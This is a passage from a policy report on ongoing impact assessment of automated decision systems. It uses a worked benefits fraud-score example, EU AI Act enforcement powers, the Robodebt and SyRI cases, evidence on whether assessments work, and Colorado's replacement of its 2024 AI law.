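Like the environmental statute, Article 27 of the AI Act sets no maximum level of harm for the agency. A legislator could add one, for example by requiring that no group of honest claimants faces needless investigations at more than twice the rate of any other group. Someone would have to choose the measure and the number, and an agency can meet a badly chosen limit without helping anyone. In the running example, the agency wrongly flags 900 of 19,800 honest claimants with irregular earnings and 600 of the 79,200 others. It could cut the ratio between the two rates from six to two by needlessly investigating 1,200 more people with regular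 earnings. A limit on each group's own rate would prevent this.

### Tools that connect a finding to a change

A limit set in advance, like those for the betting test, also needs a definite action attached. "Suspend the score if more than 1.5 per cent of honest claimants in any group face a needless investigation" leaves much less room for argument than "Review the score if wrongful flags rise". Amsterdam stopped its welfare pilot partly because it had made freedom from discrimination a condition of continuing. The agency should send its limits to the regulator with the assessment and explain any later change.

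One named official needs the authority to switch the score off without asking a committee. That official should not be the manager whose targets depend on how much fraud is found. The official also needs a workable alternative, because staff who have forgotten how to select claims by hand will find reasons to keep using the score. Selecting claims without the score for a day or two each year would show whether the alternative still works.

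Every finding should have an owner, a deadline and a consequence for missing it, such as suspension. A register of corrective actions lets the regulator see these together, but the agency must count delays from the original deadline. If the agency moves the deadline for a repair from June to September and then to December, a register that shows only the latest date will list the repair as on time.

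If approval expires after two years, the agency has to show that the score still meets its limits or stop using it, so delay counts against the agency. Under permanent approval, it can keep using the score until somebody proves a problem. But a regulator with a backlog may renew approvals without reading the evidence, or force useful systems to stop. With 500 agencies and two-year approvals, the regulator would handle 250 renewals a year. At five working days each, that would take about six full-time staff.

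Publishing unresolved findings puts pressure on an agency that has ignored private reminders. The US Government Accountability Office audits federal agencies and keeps a public list of recommendations they have not yet carried out. The benefits agency could publish which group a problem affects, how many people it has harmed and how long it has been open. It could withhold which patterns in a claim trigger a flag, so that the list would be of little use to fraudsters.

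### One alarm, from detection to closure

Suppose the agency starts using the fraud score on 1 March and sets the limit of 1.5 per cent described above. By the end of June, it has investigated all the claims flagged in March. The score wrongly flagged 75 of about 1,650 honest claimants with irregular earnings, a rate of 4.5 per cent. The table shows how the agency might deal with this and what a regulator would ask to see.

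| Day | What happens | Record to request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agency calculates the rate and finds that it exceeds the limit | The calculation, the claim numbers and the version of the score |
| 1 | An analyst rules out a fault in the data | The checks and their results |
| 2 | The named official suspends the score and releases the payments it held up | The signed decision; the payment software's entry for each release |
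| 2 | The agency informs the software company and the market surveillance authority | The messages, with the time each arrived |
| 20 | The company finds that the score treats mismatches between payslips and bank deposits as a sign of fraud | Scores for the same claims with and without that input |
| 40 | The company delivers a new version, and the agency runs old claims through it | The new version number; a test plan dated before the results |
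| 45 | The official allows a one-month trial, during which the agency keeps paying flagged claimants | An approval with an end date |
| 170 | The agency finishes investigating the claims flagged in the trial | The new rate and its margin of error |
| 180 | An official outside the fraud team closes the finding | A closure note; a list of the people harmed and what each received |

The agency can quickly run old claims through the new version to see how many of the 75 mistaken flags disappear. It also needs the live trial, because this test can't detect new mistakes about claims that nobody investigated.

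The trial gives an early signal because the agency can count flags on the same day. The old version flagged about 83 claims a month from people with irregular earnings, including about eight fraudulent ones. If the repair lowers their rate of wrongful flags to everyone else's without missing more fraud, the number of their claims flagged each month should fall to about 21.

The agency can confirm the improvement only when the investigations are complete. If they show that 13 of 1,650 honest claimants were wrongly flagged, the rate is 0.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.4 to 1.35 per cent. The whole interval is below the limit, so the agency can close the finding. A one-week trial with three wrongful flags among 380 honest claimants would give the same rate, but the interval would extend to about 2.3 per cent. The agency should therefore set the length of the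 trial beforehand and require the upper end of the interval to be within the limit.

Repairing the software does not help the people it has already harmed. From March to June, the score wrongly flagged about 300 honest claimants with irregular earnings. Some will have paid late fees on their rent or borrowed money at high interest. The agency knows who they are, so it can write to them, correct their files and compensate them without waiting for complaints. A regulator that reads only the technical part of the closure note would not notice if the agency had skipped these steps.

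### Correction, withdrawal and fines in the EU

If the agency does not suspend a risky score itself, as Article 26 of the AI Act requires, the market surveillance authority can step in once the high-risk rules apply. Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act sets out the steps:

1. The authority evaluates a system if it has sufficient reason to consider it a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must pay particular attention to risks to vulnerable groups.
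2. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the provider or deployer to correct, withdraw or recall it. The deadline can be no later than 15 working days.
3. If they do too little, the authority restricts or bans the system in its own country, or has it withdrawn or recalled. It notifies the European Commission and the other member states.
4. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other countries' authorities must take suitable measures too. If somebody objects, the Commission decides within six months of the notification.

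Fifteen working days is enough time to switch the score off, but not to complete the repair in the example, which took 40 days to deliver and 180 to confirm. An authority that accepts a promise of repair instead would leave claimants exposed to the fault in the meantime.

Withdrawal stops the software company from supplying the score to new customers, but the benefits agency could keep using its copy. A recall includes taking the system out of service or disabling it.

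Article 82 comes closest to a duty to prevent harm. If a high-risk system meets all the Act's requirements but still presents a risk, the authority must require the company or agency to remove that risk. An agency whose paperwork is in order but whose system shows a sixfold gap could therefore still have to change the system. But the duty applies only after the authority has evaluated the system and consulted the bodies that protect fundamental rights. The authority also decides how large a gap counts as a risk.

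Fines are a weaker tool against the benefits agency than an order to stop using the score, which would affect its behaviour more directly. A deployer that breaches Article 26, for example by failing to monitor its system, can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But each member state decides how far to fine its own public bodies, and a fine on the agency would mostly move money from one public budget to another.

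The Act sets no specific fine for skipping the fundamental rights impact assessment, because Article 27 is not on the list of provisions that carry a maximum fine of €15 million. Member states must still set penalties for breaching it, so the consequences could differ between countries. An organisation can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover for giving false information, but only if it gave the information in reply to a request. A misleading assessment that the agency files routinely may not be covered. The authority could close this gap by asking the agency to confirm the most important figures.

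When setting a fine, authorities consider the number of people affected, whether the organisation reported the breach itself and what it did to reduce the harm. An agency that compensates claimants early can therefore expect more lenient treatment, which gives it a reason to find the people it harmed.

### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office has stronger powers over the systems it supervises itself, such as a hiring assistant whose developer also built the underlying model. It can make a company's promises binding and reopen the case if the company breaks them, the facts change materially or the company gave misleading information. It can fine a company for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, including those missing from the general list. It must publish its decisions on breaches and binding promises, including the companies' names and any penalties.

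The AI Office can charge a company up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. For a company with yearly turnover of €1 billion, that is at most about €137,000 a day. A daily charge suits unfinished repairs better than a single fine because each further day of delay costs the company money. The company must describe the measures it has taken, but a description does not prove that they worked, so the AI Office should use its power to order access to the system before it closes a case.

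On 12 October 2026, the European Commission published draft rules for these proceedings. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google* (Rijo, 2026) describes the main provisions. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a total of ten years. A company under investigation could see the full evidence only through outside advisers, to protect the business secrets of the rivals and customers who supplied it. The Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of 2026.

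The extra time is useful only if the evidence still exists. The Act lets deployers delete some logs after six months, so a nine-year case would depend on documents the AI Office ordered the company to keep at the start.

The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the rules on time limits and access to evidence. It asks for equal treatment of the parties on procedural deadlines and better protection for third parties who give the Commission information. The request for protection is well founded, because a small employer that reports a fault in its hiring assistant may also depend on the supplier for its payroll. The supplier could guess who complained from the details in the file, even if only its lawyers read them.

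*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the European Commission's rules for cases against developers of general-purpose models. The Commission can order urgent measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there appears to be a breach and a risk of serious damage. A developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The power to act before a case is complete would be just as valuable for a fraud score, since about 75 more claimants with irregular earnings face a needless investigation each month the score is in use.

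### When does a fine deter?

An organisation that cares only about money will comply if

cost of compliance < chance of inspection × chance that the inspector recognises the violation × penalty

New York City's law on hiring tools shows how much compliance can depend on the chance of inspection. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for a continuing violation. The first violation carries at most $500, but this example ignores that lower limit. Suppose that a bias audit costs $20,000 a year and that inspectors recognise half of all violations. Suppose also that, for some employers, publishing a low impact ratio adds $50,000 a year in expected legal costs. The table shows how likely an inspection must be each year before complying becomes cheaper than not complying.

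| Days the city fines | Penalty | Inspection rate needed if only the audit costs money | Rate needed if publishing adds legal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,500 | No rate is enough | No rate is enough |
| 30 | $45,000 | 89% | No rate is enough |
| 365 | $547,500 | 7% | 26% |

The city relied mainly on complaints and reportedly received only two real ones in two years, so the maximum fine may be a weak incentive even if the city charges it for the whole year. Suppose that 2,000 employers should have published an audit and did not, and that every complaint led to an inspection. Each employer then had a 1 in 2,000 chance of inspection a year, and the expected penalty was about $137. To outweigh the cost of a $20,000 audit, the fine would have to be almost 150 times larger, or inspections almost 150 times more frequent. The city would need a new law to raise the fine, but its enforcement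 department could inspect more employers under the existing law.

European fines have a different problem, which is that the maximum for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two amounts instead of the higher. If the company behind the fraud score has a turnover of €10 million, it risks a fine of at most €300,000 for neglecting its monitoring. Suppose proper monitoring costs €60,000 a year and inspectors again recognise half of all violations. Even if the authority always imposed the maximum, it would have to inspect the company in two years out of every five for the fine to outweigh the saving.

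Inspection on that scale would need many more people than the EU has so far assigned to comparable work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that 36 people worked in the unit that evaluates general-purpose models when the Commission's enforcement powers over those models began in August. The AI Office sent the models' developers its first formal requests for information only three weeks later, on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). National authorities will supervise far more organisations once the high-risk rules apply.

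The calculation leaves out other reasons to comply. After a public finding of discrimination, the software company could lose several contracts, each worth more than the fine. Many managers also obey the law without calculating the odds. But fines are meant to influence the managers who do calculate, and a high maximum fine will not deter them if nobody checks whether they comply.

### What happened when governments ignored warnings

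The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine records on tax, benefits, work and housing, and pick out people in particular neighbourhoods who might be committing fraud. The Dutch data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, criticised the plan, but the government made it law in 2014. Civil society groups sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to private life, partly because the government would not disclose how the system calculated risk.

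The government did not appeal, and stopped using SyRI. The ruling protected people from future searches but awarded no compensation to those whose records the system had already searched. The law had not required the government to tell these people individually about the searches, and many of them could not have known that they had anything to complain about.

Australia's Robodebt scheme did more measurable damage with a much simpler method. From 2015, the government took people's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared it with what they had declared each fortnight while on benefits. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly declared no income for the other half. Averaging made it look as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when she was unemployed. Unless she could produce old payslips,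 the government demanded that she repay benefits she had been entitled to.

Officials had warnings from the start. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that debts calculated by averaging had no legal basis. An appeal would have led to a published decision, but the department did not appeal. It treated each ruling as a problem with one debt and continued to send demands to other people. A public register of unresolved findings, with a deadline for answering the legal question, would have made this much harder.

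The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. By then it had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people. It agreed in 2020 to refund about A$720 million. A class action then brought A$112 million in compensation, an average of less than A$300 per person. A royal commission reported in 2023 that officials had known of the legal doubts and misled the ombudsman who investigated the scheme. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

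## Does continuing assessment reduce harm enough to justify its cost?

No published study appears to have compared harm in similar organisations with and without a continuing algorithmic impact assessment. The evidence comes from older kinds of assessment, a few cases, and cost estimates that depend heavily on their assumptions.

### What would count as evidence

An assessment reduces harm if it changes a decision, the change makes people better off, and the organisation would not have made it anyway. The fairest test would be to choose at random which organisations start first. For example, a government could require 100 randomly chosen benefits agencies to start continuing assessments this year and another 100 to start in two years. If an outside team re-examined a random sample of investigations at all 200 before the second group started, the difference between the groups in the share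 of needless investigations would be good evidence of the assessments' effect.

Legislators rarely introduce a duty this way. A law usually applies to everyone on the same date, and the organisations that assess their systems voluntarily before then tend to be careful ones that might have treated people better even without an assessment. Reported harm is also a misleading measure. An agency that monitors its fraud score may report 1,500 needless investigations a year, while an identical agency that doesn't monitor its score will report none. The largest benefits can also be hard to measure, because when an agency drafts an assessment and decides not to buy the system, there is no system in use to study.

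Now that the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, researchers have time to measure error rates at a sample of agencies before the duties apply. Comparing error rates before and after that date would provide weaker evidence than assigning the duties at random, but much better evidence than measuring only afterward.

### What older kinds of assessment achieved

Environmental assessment has the longest record. *The Interminable Issue of Effectiveness* (Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2004) reviewed the research and concluded that assessments usually have only a moderate influence on whether officials approve a project and how developers design it. Much of that research relies on the opinions of people who took part in the assessments, and they have some reason to think their work mattered.

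Few researchers have checked environmental impact predictions against what happened. Culhane (1987), in *The Precision and Accuracy of U.S. Environmental Impact Statements*, compared 239 forecasts from 29 statements with the outcomes. Fewer than a quarter of the forecasts contained a number. Few were plainly wrong, but only about 30 per cent were clearly close to the outcome, and many were too vague to be proved wrong. In Australia, Buckley (1991) examined predictions precise enough to test and found an average accuracy of 44 per cent, where 100 per cent means the effect was exactly as large as predicted. Predictions were less accurate where the damage was worse than expected.

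An agency may be no better at predicting how a fraud score will treat claimants than a dam builder is at predicting a dam's effects. But the agency can check its prediction far more cheaply, because its own files show which fraud flags were baseless. This is a reason to spend less on the initial assessment and more on monitoring afterwards.

The best evidence that checking reduces harm comes from the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, where plants under the new arrangement also cut their pollution. The regulator there could already impose heavy penalties, so the result may not hold under a law with weak enforcement.

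*Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) compares two US departments that planned to put radio chips in travel documents and had the same duty to assess the effects on privacy. The State Department's assessment of its electronic passport was cursory, and it strengthened the passport's protection against secret reading only after a public consultation in which about 98 per cent of more than 2,300 comments were negative. The Department of Homeland Security examined privacy more seriously, which Bamberger and Mulligan attribute partly to a chief privacy officer with expertise and some independence. Two departments are too few to support a general conclusion, but the duty alone was not enough to produce a careful assessment at the State Department.

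A data protection assessment can change a product when the customer is large enough. In 2018, consultants working for the Dutch government found eight high risks in how Microsoft's Office software collected data about its users. Microsoft changed the software and its contract, and a new assessment in 2019 found that these changes had dealt with the risks. A small town with the same findings would have had much less influence.

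Amsterdam's Smart Check is the best-documented case of an algorithm being cancelled after assessment. The city cancelled it because of the live test rather than the written assessments, and it is not clear that applicants benefited from the return to caseworkers.

### Does the duty turn into paperwork?

Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, argues that companies will interpret the duty to assess in ways that suit their existing priorities, such as avoiding liability. He expects compliance staff to complete the document and engineers to carry on as before. He still supports the duty, partly because regulators would learn from the documents how companies build and test these systems, which would help them write better rules later. That benefit depends on regulators having access to the documents, which many current laws give them only on request.

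Employment law offers some evidence on which procedures are more than symbolic. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) followed 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training and rating managers on diversity did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Making specific staff or a committee responsible for progress worked better, and training was more effective where workplaces had done this. By analogy, the benefits agency would do better to give a named official authority over the fraud score than to add 20 pages to its assessment.

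Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that an "impact" is something an organisation chooses to measure as a stand-in for harm, and that it may be a poor one. If the benefits agency defines the impact of its score as "honest claims wrongly refused", it may find almost none, and it would not count a claimant who waited six weeks for her money and was then paid in full. Metcalf and colleagues want affected people to help decide what counts as an impact. A law could also fix the measure, but a fixed measure can leave out a lot, as New York's impact ratio shows.

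Monitoring for discrimination also requires data, such as ethnicity, that people may have good reason to withhold. An agency that collects this data to protect claimants could later use it against them. The Dutch tax authority recorded the nationality of people who claimed childcare benefit and used it to help select claims for checks. The country's data protection authority found this discriminatory in 2020.

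Sampling reduces this danger. Suppose an ethnic minority makes up a fifth of honest claimants, and the score wrongly flags 4.5 per cent of them and 0.8 per cent of the others. In a random sample of 2,000 people, the agency would expect about 18 wrongful flags among 400 members of the minority and 13 among the other 1,600, which is enough to establish a gap. It would not need to know the ethnicity of the other 97,000. Detecting a small gap takes far more data. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 1.5 and 1 per cent, the agency would need to know the ethnicity of about 15,400 people, half from each group.

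### What assessments cost, and who can afford them

In official estimates, the cost of complying with the AI Act depends mostly on what a company already has in place. In 2021, the European Commission put the cost of meeting the Act's requirements at about €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. That estimate doesn't include the fundamental rights impact assessment, which legislators added later. The supporting study also estimated that a company with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up.

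Environmental impact statements cost far more. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that the Energy Department had paid contractors a median of $1.4 million per statement. It also found that agencies did not routinely track these costs and that the statements' benefits were largely qualitative.

*HB 25B-1009* (2025), an analysis by Colorado's nonpartisan Legislative Council Staff, gives estimates from three state bodies of the cost of complying with the state's 2024 AI law, as a proposed bill would have modified it. These estimates concern the state government's own systems.

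| State body | Yearly cost | Staff | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Information Technology | $5.4 million | 33 | Reviewing every state IT system to see whether the law applies |
| Courts | $839,000 | 6.8 | Changes to the probation system, documentation, audits and appeals |
| Department of Regulatory Agencies | $141,000 | 1 | A compliance analyst |

Most of the money would have gone to identifying which systems the law covered, which should take less work once a state has an inventory. The legislative staff did not add these sums to the bill's cost, because they arose from the 2024 law and agencies could request them in the yearly budget. The original estimate for that law included no money for any agency, on the assumption that the state's systems followed rules written by people. Software suppliers then added generative AI to products the state already used.

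We cannot compare any of these figures with a measured benefit, but the benefits agency can calculate how much harm the assessment must prevent to justify its cost. In the earlier example, testing updates and reassessing the score took 103 working days a year, which comes to €41,200 at an assumed €400 a day. If each needless investigation costs the agency €150 in staff time and the claimant €200 in late fees and lost work, the assessment pays for itself by preventing 118 of the 1,500 needless investigations a year. Closing the sixfold gap would prevent about 750 and save €262,500. Leaving aside the cost of closing the gap, the assessment is therefore worth its cost if it has at least a 16 per cent chance of leading the agency to close it.

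The same work costs just as much for a small town with 2,000 claims a year, but the town makes about 30 needless investigations a year, and preventing all of them would save only €10,500. This is the best argument for exempting small organisations. However, an honest claimant in the town is as likely to lose her rent money as one in the city. If 20 such towns used the same score in the same way and shared an assessment, each would pay about €2,100 and save about €5,250 by closing the gap.

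### Why Colorado repealed its yearly assessments

Colorado came closer than any other US state to requiring continuing assessment across the private sector. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), deployers had to assess each high-risk system at least once a year, and within 90 days after a substantial modification became available. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, data and performance, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken against it, and monitoring after launch. Deployers also had to check each year that the system was not causing discrimination, and to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that it had caused any.

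Before Governor Jared Polis signed the law, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned him that small businesses feared the cost of compliance and lawsuits under a patchwork of state laws. Polis signed the bill in May 2024 "with reservations", criticising its "complex compliance regime", according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. Attempts to agree on amendments failed in 2025, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) moved the law's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

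In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. The suit challenged parts of the law on free speech and equal protection grounds, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), an update from a privacy advocacy group. The attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement. By then a working group appointed by Polis had drafted a replacement. Lawmakers introduced it on 1 May and passed it 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official record of the bill. Polis signed it on 14 May, so the duty to assess never took effect.

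The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | At least yearly, and after substantial modifications | None |
| Check for discrimination | Yearly | None |
| Before a decision | Tell the person about the system and its purpose | Give notice that the technology is in use; a prominent public notice is enough |
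| After an unfavourable decision | Reasons, correction of data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible | An explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Records | All assessments, until three years after the system's last use | Evidence of compliance, for three years after each decision |
| Small deployers | Those with fewer than 50 staff exempt from assessments, on certain conditions | No exemption for size |

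The 2026 law improves some things. Developers must tell deployers about material updates, and the human reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must not simply default to the system's output. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out that the law also covers nonprofits and organisations too small for California's rules.

Supporters backed the bill for different reasons. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce wanted to keep the state competitive, while the American Civil Liberties Union's state branch valued the explanations people would receive (Axios, *Colorado's new AI bill wins support from key players*, 2026). The state's technology association called the bill "more workable" and said it better reflected the difference between developers and deployers (TSS Colorado, *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*). In the same article, the head of the state's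 AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, said the bill might be "the best we can do right now" but did not protect workers properly. The federation objected to losing the discrimination analyses. Javier Mabrey, a Democratic representative who voted for the bill, told lawmakers that people should be able to sue (The Colorado Sun, 2026).

Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, blamed the failure of Colorado's 2024 AI law on the Trump administration's opposition to state regulation and the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent on lobbying. He complained that the new bill had "no testing, no requirements" (Colorado Newsline's *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026)).

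The assessment in Colorado's 2024 law was less burdensome than some critics implied. Deployers needed to include only information reasonably available to them, could cover comparable systems in one document, and could reuse a similar assessment done for another law. The attorney general could see an assessment only by requesting it, and the public had no right to see it. Because no deployer had to complete one, Colorado has no evidence on whether the assessments would have cost too much or prevented any discrimination.

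The dispute is now over the detailed rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the state had published no quantitative estimate of the rules' cost to businesses, and asked for at least 12 more months to comply. EPIC argued that the draft would let deployers avoid responsibility for harm. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before he acts. The legislature has budgeted for less than half of one lawyer's time for one year to write the rules. Legislative Council Staff (2026) assumes in *SB 26-189* that existing staff will handle complaints.

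### What one person's appeal can't reveal

The 2024 law combined individual rights with a yearly study of the whole system. The 2026 law keeps most of the individual rights, but those rights may not reveal a serious disparity, even when everyone follows the rules.

By June, the hiring tool in the earlier example selected 54 per cent of the men but only 39 per cent of the women, because more of the women had gaps in their work history. If the tool rejected a woman in Colorado for such a gap, she would receive an explanation and could ask for a correction, but her record is accurate, and the law does not require companies to correct predictions or scores. If she appealed, a conscientious reviewer would see a real gap and might well uphold the rejection. The same could happen to every woman who appealed without anyone finding the disparity, because finding it requires comparing all the applicants.

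Counting appeals doesn't solve the problem. At the benefits agency, the score wrongly flags 900 honest claimants with irregular earnings and 600 others. If a tenth of each group appeals, the agency receives 90 appeals from the first group and 60 from the second. It can see that the first group is wrongly flagged at six times the rate only if it accounts for the second group being four times as large. If claimants with irregular earnings appeal half as often because they work several jobs and have less time, the agency receives 45 appeals from them and 60 from the others, so the score appears to harm them less.

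Many of these claimants would have no appeal under the Colorado law anyway. The decisions it covers exclude activities relating to fraud prevention technology, so the fraud score may be entirely exempt. Even without that exclusion, the law grants a right to human review only after an adverse outcome, and a claimant whom the agency investigates needlessly and then pays in full may not have had one.

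Appeals are better than assessments at finding errors in a single file. Suppose the agency's software has attached another woman's wages to a claimant's record. One such mistake barely changes any group's error rate, so an assessment would miss it, but the claimant would recognise it when she saw the name of an employer she had never worked for. If the agency records why each appeal succeeded, it can also check whether the software has mixed up other people's records.
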